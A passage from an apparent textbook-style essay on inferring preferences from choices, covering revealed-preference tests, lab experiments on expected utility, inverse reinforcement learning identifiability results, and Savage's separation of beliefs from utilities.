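| 3 | 1 | (3, 10) | (4, 6), with money to spare |

The choice of (4, 4) implies 2u(4) ≥ u(6) + u(3), and the choice of (6, 6) implies 2u(6) ≥ u(4) + u(10). Adding these and simplifying gives u(4) + u(6) ≥ u(3) + u(10). But the choice of (3, 10) implies the opposite, u(3) + u(10) > u(4) + u(6), because more money is better and (4, 6) was strictly cheaper. A rival theory that gives extra weight to the worse payment can explain all three choices.

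Real budgets contain infinitely many alternatives, so one cannot list every inequality. Polisson and colleagues prove that it is enough to check a finite grid made from the amounts the person chose, plus zero. If she chose (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3), the grid contains every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 6, and a computer can search for seven utilities, one for each amount, that increase with the amount and satisfy the resulting inequalities. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, address a harder case in which the observer doesn't know the probabilities either. They find a condition on asset purchases that holds if and only if some probabilities and a risk-averse utility function explain the data. They also show that data generated by well-known rival theories can violate this condition, so it excludes more than random behaviour.

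### How people do, and how random choices would do

For *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) recruited 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch households. Each participant made 25 decisions online, each time dividing points between two accounts along a budget line, which set how many points in one account they had to give up for a point in the other. A computer then picked one of the accounts, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted.

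The efficiency index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's violations. The index was lower among older participants and those with less income or education, but the differences between groups were at most about five percentage points. Among household members responsible for the finances, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the index measures something that persists outside the experiment, although the correlation doesn't show that consistent choices increased wealth.

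A person can choose badly and still have a high index. A participant who puts every point into the same account scores a perfect 1, because she maximises the utility function "points in account 1". Yet she often buys the more expensive points for no reason, since both accounts are equally likely to pay. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and treated it as another of the person's choices. The mirror image of taking (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) is taking (1, 4) at prices (1, 2), and together the two choices reproduce the fruit buyer's violation. With the mirror images included, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

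A single choice can refute a model that assumes utility depends only on the amounts and their probabilities, and that more money is better. Under this model, choosing (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) is a mistake, because (2, 5) also costs 9 and puts more in each account than (1, 4), which is (4, 1) with the accounts swapped. If utility may be any function of the two accounts, the observer needs several choices because the model assumes less.

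Low scores can also have more than one explanation. Choi and colleagues mention slips with the mouse, simple rules of thumb, and influences on utility that the experimenter did not record. Choices still pass the test if such an influence stays fixed throughout the experiment, but they can fail if it changes from one decision to the next, even if the person is maximising a utility function over outcomes that the experimenter has not distinguished.

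How much a pass shows depends on how often random choices would pass the same test. Economists call a test powerful if random choices usually fail it. The fruit buyer's two budget lines cross at 3 apples and 3 pears, and she fails only if she buys more than 3 apples when apples are more expensive and more than 3 pears when pears are more expensive. Each of those ranges covers a third of its budget line, so someone who picks a random point on each line fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and passes with probability 8/9. If the lines did not cross, no pair of choices could fail the test.

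A utility model quickly becomes easier to refute as people make more choices on crossing budgets. Polisson and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 93 Berkeley students made 50 choices each, giving 1,225 pairs of choices to compare per student. Only 16 students satisfied GARP exactly, but about 80% had a consistency index of at least 0.9. A negligible share of 25,000 simulated people who chose at random reached 0.9, so the students' consistency is evidence that they were not choosing at random.

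Expected utility did less well, fitting 64% of the students at the same threshold when the two states were equally likely and 39% when their probabilities were 1/3 and 2/3. A more flexible theory, in which people can distort the probabilities, fitted 72% of the latter group. Because more flexible theories fit more people, Polisson and colleagues also subtract the share of random choices that each theory would fit from the share of students it fits. The share of random choices was close to zero for every theory, and plain utility maximisation, the least specific, did best by this measure. Even random data selected to satisfy GARP almost never satisfied expected utility, so general consistency alone does not explain the 64% and 39%.

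*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito) reports another experiment, in which most people's choices fit some utility function. Participants adjusted to price changes in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not by enough to fit the theory. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the conditions for expected utility together. For the vast majority of participants, violations of independence, the condition that Allais-style choices violate, were small compared with failures to rank options consistently or to prefer plainly better lotteries. Much of expected utility's poor fit may therefore come from conditions that its best-known rivals share.

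### Paying for one choice out of many

These experiments need many choices from each person, but paying for all of them would cause a problem because, as noted earlier, someone who has just won a prize may care less about the next one. Choi and colleagues instead had each participant make 25 decisions, then paid for one that the computer picked at random. Participants didn't know in advance which decision would count, so they had a reason to take all of them seriously. The experimenter therefore learns what each person would do in 25 situations, though only one affects the payment.

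The method works exactly for someone who maximises expected utility. Her expected utility from the whole experiment is the average of the expected utilities of the 25 decisions, so she does best by treating each decision as if it were the only one.

This argument relies on the independence condition, which the Allais choices violate. Suppose someone prefers a sure million to a 10/11 chance of five million, but also prefers lottery D, a 10% chance of five million, to lottery C, an 11% chance of a million. An experimenter asks her to choose between the sure million and the gamble, but will pay out on her choice only with probability 0.11 and otherwise give her nothing. If she considers the whole arrangement, she is choosing between C and D, so she takes the gamble. The experimenter then wrongly concludes that she would give up a sure million for it. The method still works for her if she considers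 each question in isolation. People may well do this, but it is a further assumption about how they choose.

### Options that a chooser does not rank

A forced choice also hides the difference between indifference and having no ranking. Suppose a graduate has places at a law school and a music conservatory, and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, adding £100 to the law school's offer should make her prefer it. But she may still prefer neither, even with the extra £100, if she has no ranking of two such different lives. Her preferences are then incomplete, so no expected-utility function can represent them.

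One choice between a place to study law and a place to study music cannot reveal a gap in a student's ranking, but several choices can. Suppose she picks law over music, and on another occasion picks music over law with £100. If she ranks all the options, law is at least as good as music, and music is at least as good as law with £100. Law would then be at least as good as law with £100, which is false if she likes money at all. Random error could also explain her choices, but an observer could separate the two explanations by varying the payment. If she makes errors around a complete ranking, even small sums should make her choose law a little more often, while a gap in her ranking could leave her choices unchanged until the payment is large. If she happens to choose law every time, her choices fit a complete ranking whether or not she has one.

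A gap in her preferences doesn't have to cost her money. She could swap law with £100 for music, since she doesn't rank one above the other, and then swap music for plain law, ending up £100 poorer. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option strictly worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up law with £100, she keeps music when someone offers her plain law. As long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy never requires her to act against a preference.

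An observer who records only the current offer will find her inconsistent. When she holds a place at the conservatory, she refuses plain law if she once gave up law with £100, but may accept it if she never had that offer. Recording the earlier offers explains the difference, but it does not produce a utility function over the three prizes, because her choices taken together still rank plain law at least as high as law with £100. Although she never throws money away, her behaviour refutes every expected-utility model in which more money is better and only the final prize matters.

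## Recovering the utility function when beliefs are known

Even when a system's choices pass tests like these, many utility functions usually fit them. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find these functions from the system's policy, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a good policy given a reward function. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice".

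*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and explains why someone who already has the policy might still want the reward function. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past purchases don't directly show what people would do under a lower one. But economists could estimate car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then calculate what people with those preferences would do under other rates.

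For now, suppose that the system acts optimally and knows exactly what its actions cause, and that the observer knows this too.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

A mouse is in a corridor of three squares, z, y and x, from left to right. At each step it can move left, move right or stay where it is, and the run never ends. Wherever it starts, it walks to x and stays there. It receives a reward R(s) for every step it spends on square s, and its discount factor γ is 0.9.

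Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result, a policy π is optimal if and only if

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The terms have the following meanings:

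- R is the list of rewards, one for each state.
- P_a is a table of transition probabilities. Its row for state s gives the chance of each next state if the agent takes action a in s. P_π is the same table for the actions that the policy chooses.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The product (I − γP_π)^(−1)R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows the policy. Call this list V.

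P_πV is the average value of the next state under the policy's action, and P_aV is the same average under action a. The condition requires the policy's action to do at least as well as every alternative in every state.

For the mouse, V(x) = 10R(x), V(y) = R(y) + 9R(x) and V(z) = R(z) + 0.9R(y) + 8.1R(x). Staying on x must be at least as good as stepping back to y, so R(x) ≥ R(y). Leaving z must be at least as good as staying there, so R(z) ≤ 0.9R(x) + 0.1R(y). All the other comparisons follow from these two.

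If we list the rewards in the order z, y, x, then (0, 0, 1) satisfies both conditions. So does (0, 0.7, 1), for a mouse that likes y nearly as much as x. So does (0.8, 0, 1), for a mouse that leaves a good square and crosses a worthless one to reach a slightly better one.

The indifferent agent's rewards, (0, 0, 0), also satisfy the conditions. Multiplying any matrix by a list of zeros gives zeros, so R = 0 satisfies Ng and Russell's condition for every policy in every environment. Each condition requires some weighted sum of rewards to be at least zero, so doubling a solution or adding two solutions together gives another solution. The solutions therefore form a region with flat sides that meet at R = 0, and this region may be very large.

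If the observer has seen only a path and not the whole policy, the region is larger still, because Amin and Singh then accept any reward under which at least one policy consistent with the path is optimal. Suppose R(y) = 0 and R(x) = 1, and the observer has only seen the mouse walk from y to x. The upper limit on R(z) rises from 0.9 to 1, because the mouse might have stayed on z if it had started there.

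Many methods pick one reward from the region by a rule of thumb. Ng and Russell favour rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. Amin and Singh tested this rule on a simulated agent in 10 × 10 mazes, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried many mazes and penalty settings, but used only one maze at a time. Even with the best combination, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged more than 5.

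### Ambiguities that further experiments remove

Amin and Singh call an ambiguity representational if no experiment could remove it. When runs never end, the zero point and unit of a reward function are ambiguous in this way, as they are for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Any reward function that isn't constant can therefore be put in a standard form by shifting and rescaling it so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1.

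Constant rewards are also a representational problem, because an indifferent agent may happen to act exactly like an agent with a goal, however many environments we observe it in. A method that always recognised indifferent agents would therefore sometimes misjudge agents with goals. Amin and Singh require a method to find the reward, in standard form, only when it isn't constant.

They call the remaining ambiguity experimental. It is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any tried so far. For example, suppose the true rewards are R(x) = 1, R(z) = 0 and R(y) = 0.7, and the experimenter knows only the first two. The mouse's behaviour in the corridor is consistent with any value of R(y) from 0 to 1.

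The experimenter can narrow this down by rebuilding the floor. From y, one action now keeps the mouse there permanently, and the other sends it permanently to x with probability p and to z otherwise. Staying is worth R(y)/(1 − γ) and the lottery is worth p/(1 − γ), so the mouse takes the lottery only if p exceeds 0.7.

| Chance of x in the lottery | What the mouse does | What the choice implies |
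|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | stays on y | R(y) ≥ 0.5 |
| 0.75 | takes the lottery | R(y) ≤ 0.75 |
| 0.625 | stays on y | R(y) ≥ 0.625 |

After three choices, R(y) must lie between 0.625 and 0.75, and each further choice halves the interval. This is how von Neumann and Morgenstern's traveller revealed the utility of Bangkok, except that the lottery is now part of the environment.

Amin and Singh turn this into a general procedure for an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities. They prove that for any non-constant reward, the procedure's estimate is within ε of the true reward, written in standard form, in every state. They give the number of experiments as O(log(d/ε)), where d is the number of states and one experiment means observing the agent's complete policy in one environment.

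Few experiments are needed because one environment can test many choices at once. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way, and then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a lottery, testing all of these states simultaneously. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, seven experiments are enough for each of the three stages, or 21 in total.

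Few experimenters have this much control, but they may be able to move walls. Suppose the mouse must choose between a short route to y and a longer route to x, with nothing of value on the way. If R(y) = 0.7, it goes to x when x is three steps further away, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. It goes to y when x is four steps further away, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. From these two choices, an observer who knows the discount factor can infer that R(y) is between 0.66 and 0.73.

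If the experimenter has only a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the environment guaranteed to exclude the largest volume of the remaining rewards. They prove that this method excludes almost as much as the best possible plan, using at most a logarithmic factor more experiments.

### What noisy choices reveal

An agent that maximises exactly reveals which of two options it prefers, but not by how much. A noisy agent can reveal both. The standard model is an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, and a larger λ makes it more random. The optimal policy is

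π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the agent's total value in s, including the entropy term. If we take the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities and multiply it by λ, we get the difference between their values.

Suppose the mouse makes a one-off choice between y, worth 0.7, and an even chance of x or z, worth 0.5. If λ = 0.1, the odds in favour of y are e² (about 7.4) to 1, so the mouse chooses y 88% of the time. An observer who knows λ can infer from this single lottery that the two options differ in value by 0.2, and so that R(y) = 0.7. The scale of the rewards is also no longer arbitrary, since doubling them would raise the 88% to 98%.

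But in a single environment this model still fits everything. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) v(s'),

where T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states s', and v can be any function of the state. If v is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is just λ times the logarithm of its probability. This is Shah's recipe for noisy agents, and it even works for the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8.

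This is always possible because there are more rewards than independent numbers in the policy. With three squares and three actions, the corridor has nine rewards f(s, a). The policy has only six independent numbers, because the three probabilities on each square must add up to 1. That leaves three values of v, one for each square, that can be chosen freely.

Cao and colleagues explain that the value of an action combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to, and a policy in one environment doesn't separate the two. Suppose a mouse can press a left lever, which opens room A, or a right lever, which opens room B, and the run ends in the room. It presses the left lever with probability 0.8. Let d be how much more it likes pressing the left lever than the right one, and g how much more room A is worth to it than room B. Then

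d + g = λ log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39λ,

and any split between d and g fits. If the experimenter swaps the rooms, the left lever leads to room B and the difference in value becomes d − g. If the mouse now presses the left lever with probability 0.2, then d − g ≈ −1.39λ, so d = 0 and the mouse cares only about the rooms. If it still presses the left lever with probability 0.8, then g = 0 and it cares only about the levers. At 0.5, the two matter equally.

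Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If their problems differ enough, in a sense the theorem makes precise, then at most one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant.

The model is testable because there may be no reward function that fits both policies. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested random environments with 18 states and 5 actions. A reward function then has 90 values, one for each action in each state, while a policy has only 72 independent probabilities, so some reward function always fits a single policy. Policies in two environments have 144 independent probabilities between them. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour,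 which leaves a shared reward function only 89 values to fit them with, so most pairs of policies fit no shared reward function.

Rolland and colleagues also provide a practical test of whether two environments differ enough to identify a reward that two experts share. For each action, they place the matrices I − γT for the two environments side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations that the two policies provide. All 100 random pairs of environments passed, as did a pair of 10 × 10 grids that differed only in how often the agent moved at random, and one grid with two different discount factors.

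Passing this test does not guarantee a good estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations also need to be well conditioned, because otherwise small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

The choice of environments matters even more when demonstrations are hard to obtain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) proposes a method that first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly requests demonstrations in whichever one would add the most new information. The loss from acting on the estimated reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, even in the worst of the available environments. This rate does not depend on how many environments there are. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the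 expert's noise level is known. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

### Rewards that stay hidden

An observer cannot identify some rewards, however many environments they try. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Suppose a mouse gets 5 extra units of reward on each windy day. It cannot affect the wind, so the bonus adds the same amount to the value of every action and never changes what the mouse does. The observer has the same problem with the mouse that cannot move its cheese.

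An observer can still predict behaviour when the reward is hidden like this. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid in which wind pushes the agent, and observed experts under different wind distributions. Observing more than four experts added nothing. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it acted optimally under a new wind distribution.

They show that this holds in general. Every reward that fits the expert's behaviour in the observed environments leads to optimal behaviour in a new one if and only if the expert's behaviour in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

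Assuming a particular form for the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a firm whose productivity fluctuates on its own, the reward could not be identified from experts in two environments. Rolland and colleagues could recover it exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner also tries to recover less than the exact reward. It varies the situation another player faces to learn only what matters strategically about that player's reward.

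### Which ambiguities change predictions

Another ambiguity arises if the reward can depend on which state the agent lands in. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace a reward R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

without changing the optimal policy. This is known as potential shaping. Suppose Φ is 0 on square z and 5 on square y, and γ = 0.9. Stepping from z to y then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Stepping back costs 5, which is worth 4.5 after one step of discounting, so a round trip gains nothing. The observer cannot tell whether the mouse enjoys approaching y or only values being somewhere.

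Potential shaping preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, so rebuilding the floor cannot reveal it. This is consistent with the result that two environments can determine the reward, because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. The shaping bonus also depends on where the action leads, so its expected value changes with the floor, and no fixed reward for that state and action can replace it.

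Potential shaping never leads to a wrong prediction as long as the discount factor stays the same. If the discount factor falls to 0.5 but the bonuses don't change, the round trip earns 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2, so the shaped reward makes pacing back and forth look attractive.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of when ambiguity about the reward function matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if reward functions that would produce the same data always give the same answer for that use. For example, if we only want the best policy for the environment in which we observed an optimal agent, any reward function with the same optimal actions will do.

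A new environment can turn a harmless ambiguity into a serious one. Suppose a step right from y usually reaches x, but the mouse slips and stays on y with probability 0.2. Compare two possible rewards for this step:

- The first gives 1 for reaching x and 0 for slipping. Its average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.
- The second gives 2 for reaching x and −4 for slipping. Its average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

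We cannot tell the two rewards apart from any behaviour on this floor. But if the chance of slipping rises to 0.5, the first reward averages 0.5 and the second averages −1, so a mouse with the second reward may refuse to take the step.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. They consider any reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target value for each action whose effects differ between the two. They show that some other reward has the same averages as the first in the old environment, but has the target values as its averages for those actions in the new one. Even a perfect record of the old policy therefore guarantees nothing about the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to.

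The table compares three sources of data, each from one environment, using the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues derive.

| Data from one environment | Rewards that fit equally well | Enough to find the best policy in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An exactly optimal policy that uses every tied action | All rewards with the same optimal actions | No |
| A noisy policy with a known noise level | Those that differ by potential shaping, or by reallocating reward between landing states without changing the average | No |
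| A ranking of all lotteries over whole trajectories | Those that differ in scale, by potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, or on transitions that cannot occur | Yes, if the discount factor is the same and every transition there could also occur in the old environment |

The ranking of lotteries is the most informative kind of data, but an observer rarely has it, because most of these lotteries never come up as choices.

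*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. In a single environment with fixed transitions and starting states, a noisy agent's behaviour still determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to its value on events with zero probability.

Environments also differ in how much they reveal about the utility function. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grids that contain the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned only in the second may fail in the first.

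### One reward for every environment

All the methods that combine environments assume that the agent's reward function is the same in each. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policies, so the old rules predict behaviour poorly under the new policies. This gives economists a good reason to look for something that stays the same, and preferences are an obvious candidate.

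But preferences may change too. A mouse that has eaten well in the first maze may care less about cheese in the second, and a moving floor may frighten it. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single expert whose environment changes over time, instead of finding several experts with the same reward. This suits economic data, but the expert's tastes may also change over that time.

If the modeller lets the reward differ freely between environments, the utility model can again fit any behaviour. Suppose the mouse presses the left lever with probability 0.8 both before and after the experimenter swaps the rooms. If the reward is shared, the mouse must like the lever, but if the rewards are separate, the modeller can say that it preferred room A before the swap and room B afterwards. Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that fits whatever the mouse does in each environment. In the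 environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the modeller would have 180 rewards to explain 144 probabilities.

Calling this a single reward function doesn't help if the function may depend on which environment the agent is in. The modeller can then use the environment, as one more part of the history, to copy the policy into the utility function.

A modeller who assumes the reward is the same across environments can estimate it from two of them and predict behaviour in a third. If the prediction fails, the agent's reward may have changed, the agent may have misunderstood the new environment, or it may not choose the way the modeller assumes.

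## Separating goals from beliefs and mistakes

The moving floor described earlier reverses a mouse's steps, and a mouse that has not noticed this will keep losing the cheese. If an observer assumes that the mouse knows what its steps do, inverse reinforcement learning will lead her to conclude that it wants to avoid cheese, and more data from the same floor will only make her more confident. But the mouse may like cheese and either have a false belief about the floor or understand the floor and choose badly. The observer has to work out its goals, beliefs and choice rule from its behaviour alone.

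### Bets that reveal beliefs and utilities

Leonard Savage's theorem, published in 1954, recovers beliefs and utilities together for an agent who chooses consistently. It starts from a set of states, each of which settles everything the agent is unsure about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. If the agent's ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms, there is a probability p for each state and a utility u for each outcome such that she ranks acts by

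Σ p(s) × u(the act's outcome in state s).

The sum becomes an integral when there are infinitely many states. If utility depends only on the outcome, then p is unique and u is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

The experimenter infers the probabilities from choices between bets. Suppose a bettor can have £100 if it rains tomorrow or £100 if it stays dry. If she picks the first, she considers rain more likely. To get a number, the experimenter compares the rain bet with bets on four coin tosses, which have 16 possible sequences that she considers equally likely. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on five of these sequences, but prefers betting on six of them to betting on rain, her probability of rain is between 5/16 and 6/16. More tosses narrow the range. The coin tosses then serve as lotteries with known chances, and the experimenter can measure her utilities as von Neumann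 and Morgenstern did.

A person's choice between bets on two events shows which event she thinks is more likely only if the size of the prize doesn't affect her choice. One of Savage's axioms requires this, and another requires her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state.

Savage's theorem requires more counterfactual choices than any experiment could provide, because the agent must rank every way of assigning outcomes to states. Three outcomes and ten states already give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of these assignments, called acts, and Savage's axioms require infinitely many states. They also require constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, such as a walk that leaves the walker wet whether or not it rains.

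A modeller can avoid impossible acts by using outcomes such as "£100", which someone can pay in any weather. But £100 may matter more to the bettor on a wet day, when she needs a taxi. Describing the outcome as "£100 on a day when she needs a taxi" stops its value from varying, but that outcome can't occur on a dry day, so the constant act is impossible again.

With infinitely many states, Savage's theory also allows an agent to be indifferent between two acts when one pays more in every state. Suppose a machine picks a positive whole number, and the agent gives each number probability zero. The theory allows this because it requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. One act pays nothing, and the other pays £1/n if the machine picks n. Suppose also that the agent's utility is proportional to money. The first thousand numbers together have probability zero, and every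 later number pays less than £1/1,000, so the expected gain from the second act is below £1/1,000. Repeating the argument with the first million or billion numbers lowers this limit further, so the expected gain must be zero and the agent is indifferent.

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, gave an example of an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms but will swap an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. An April 2026 blog post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, argues that every preference satisfying the axioms has some such failure, although its proof needs an extra axiom of set theory when the set of states is uncountable. That claim is too strong, because the construction requires arbitrarily small improvements. *Savage Without Monotonicity* states the result as a conditional one that several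 restrictions would block. Wakker showed that the failure does not arise for acts with finitely many outcomes, so an experimenter with a fixed list of prizes will never encounter it. The result still weakens the argument that agents who satisfy Savage's axioms never choose dominated options.

### The same bets with different probabilities

Suppose the bettor is indifferent between a ticket that pays a prize if it rains and one that pays the same prize if it stays dry. The obvious conclusion is that she puts the chance of rain at 0.5. But she may instead put it at 0.25 and value the prize three times as much in the rain. If the prize has utility 2 in the rain and 2/3 in the dry, the tickets score

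0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

This works for every act. Take any other probabilities q that give no state a probability of zero, and let the utility of outcome x in state s be

v(s, x) = (p(s)/q(s)) × u(x).

Then q(s) × v(s, x) = p(s) × u(x) in every state, so every act keeps the same score. Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the new model therefore satisfies all of Savage's axioms, including the two meant to keep utility independent of the state. Those two axioms keep the order of the outcomes the same in every state, but they allow the differences in utility between outcomes to be larger in some states than in others.

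An example that Baccelli takes from Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane shows that even money has no obvious constant value. A trader bets on tomorrow's exchange rate, when a dollar will buy either one euro or half a euro. She is indifferent between winning a dollar at the first rate and winning a dollar at the second. An observer who treats a dollar as the constant prize infers that she considers the two rates equally likely. But a euro is worth one dollar at the first rate and two at the second. If her utility is proportional to dollars, she values winning a euro at the second rate twice as much as winning one at the first, so an observer who treats a euro as the constant prize infers that she gives the first rate a probability of 1/3.

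The table shows which further tests would separate the two explanations of the rain bets.

| Test | Chance of rain 0.5, prize equally valuable | Chance of rain 0.25, prize worth three times as much in rain |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses between the tickets | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| She sees clouds that she considers twice as likely before rain | Values the rain ticket twice as much as the dry one | Values the rain ticket twice as much as the dry one |
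| She adopts a forecaster's 40% chance of rain | Prefers the dry ticket | Prefers the rain ticket |
| She can double the chance of rain | The dry ticket becomes worthless | The dry ticket keeps two-thirds of its value |

Watching her learn from the clouds can't tell the two models apart, because the clouds change the odds by the same factor in both. The forecast can, but only if the experimenter already knows that she believes the forecaster.

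### Proposals for fixing the split

The simplest proposal is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* notes that Savage's unique probabilities rest on this assumption, which Karni calls a convention with no implications for choice. The assumption may be reasonable for small cash prizes, but it is much less reasonable for an insurance policy that pays out when its owner falls ill.

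The economist Jacques Drèze proposed letting the agent influence which state occurs. Suppose the bettor can seed the clouds at no cost, and without a ticket she doesn't care whether it rains. If seeding multiplies the value of a rain ticket by r and the value of a dry ticket by t, the new probabilities are r × p(rain) and t × (1 − p(rain)). They must add up to 1, so

p(rain) = (1 − t)/(r − t).

If r = 2, her original probability of rain was 1/4 when t = 2/3 and 1/2 when t = 0. Seeding must change the chance of rain without changing how much she values the prize in either kind of weather.

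Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed how to measure utilities that vary with the state, using hypothetical lotteries that determine both the prize and the state. The experimenter might ask a bettor to compare a certain prize on a dry day with a one-in-three chance of the prize on a rainy day. If she is indifferent, the prize is worth three times as much to her in the rain, and the experimenter can then work out her probability of rain from her ordinary bets. But the experimenter can't control the weather to offer these lotteries for real, and so has to rely on what she says she would prefer.

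Others go further and accept direct reports of belief. Baccelli cites Robert Nau's view that the theory should treat probability as a basic concept, which people reveal by stating it. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli argued that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. He was a little more optimistic about choices in his 2019 paper, where he argued that the assumptions that make Drèze's approach work also allow an observer to identify beliefs without that approach, and that theories other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem. None of this helps with an agent that doesn't choose what is best by its own beliefs and utilities.

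### A goal, its opposite or no goal at all

In the rain example, the bettor prefers winning to losing under both explanations. If we don't know the choice rule either, we can't tell whether the bettor prefers winning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

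Any reward function fits any policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The table gives three planner-reward pairs that fit the mouse that follows the cheese.

| Reward | Planner | What would help the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cheese is good | Chooses the best action | Moving the cheese closer |
| Reaching the cheese is bad | Chooses the worst action | Taking the cheese away |
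| Everything is equally good | Outputs the observed policy | Nothing |

Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it gives the second pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also include Shah's method, which rewards the agent for doing what its policy does anyway, and a version of it with both signs reversed.

All these pairs predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict the mouse can use any of them. But the choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to help it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is a possible reward function under which it will lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

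Changing the environment distinguished the mouse that likes a lever from the one that likes a room, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity. A mouse that hates cheese and always does the opposite of what it wants will follow the cheese through every maze. Likewise, the planner that outputs the observed policy can include the mouse's behaviour in every possible maze.

One might expect simplicity to settle the matter, since a mouse that keeps choosing what it hates seems an extravagant hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and argue in two steps that simplicity doesn't help:

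1. Start with the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into a planner that ignores its input, or into a reward for following it. These artificial pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.
2. Reversing both signs in a reasonable pair takes very little code, so a reasonable goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

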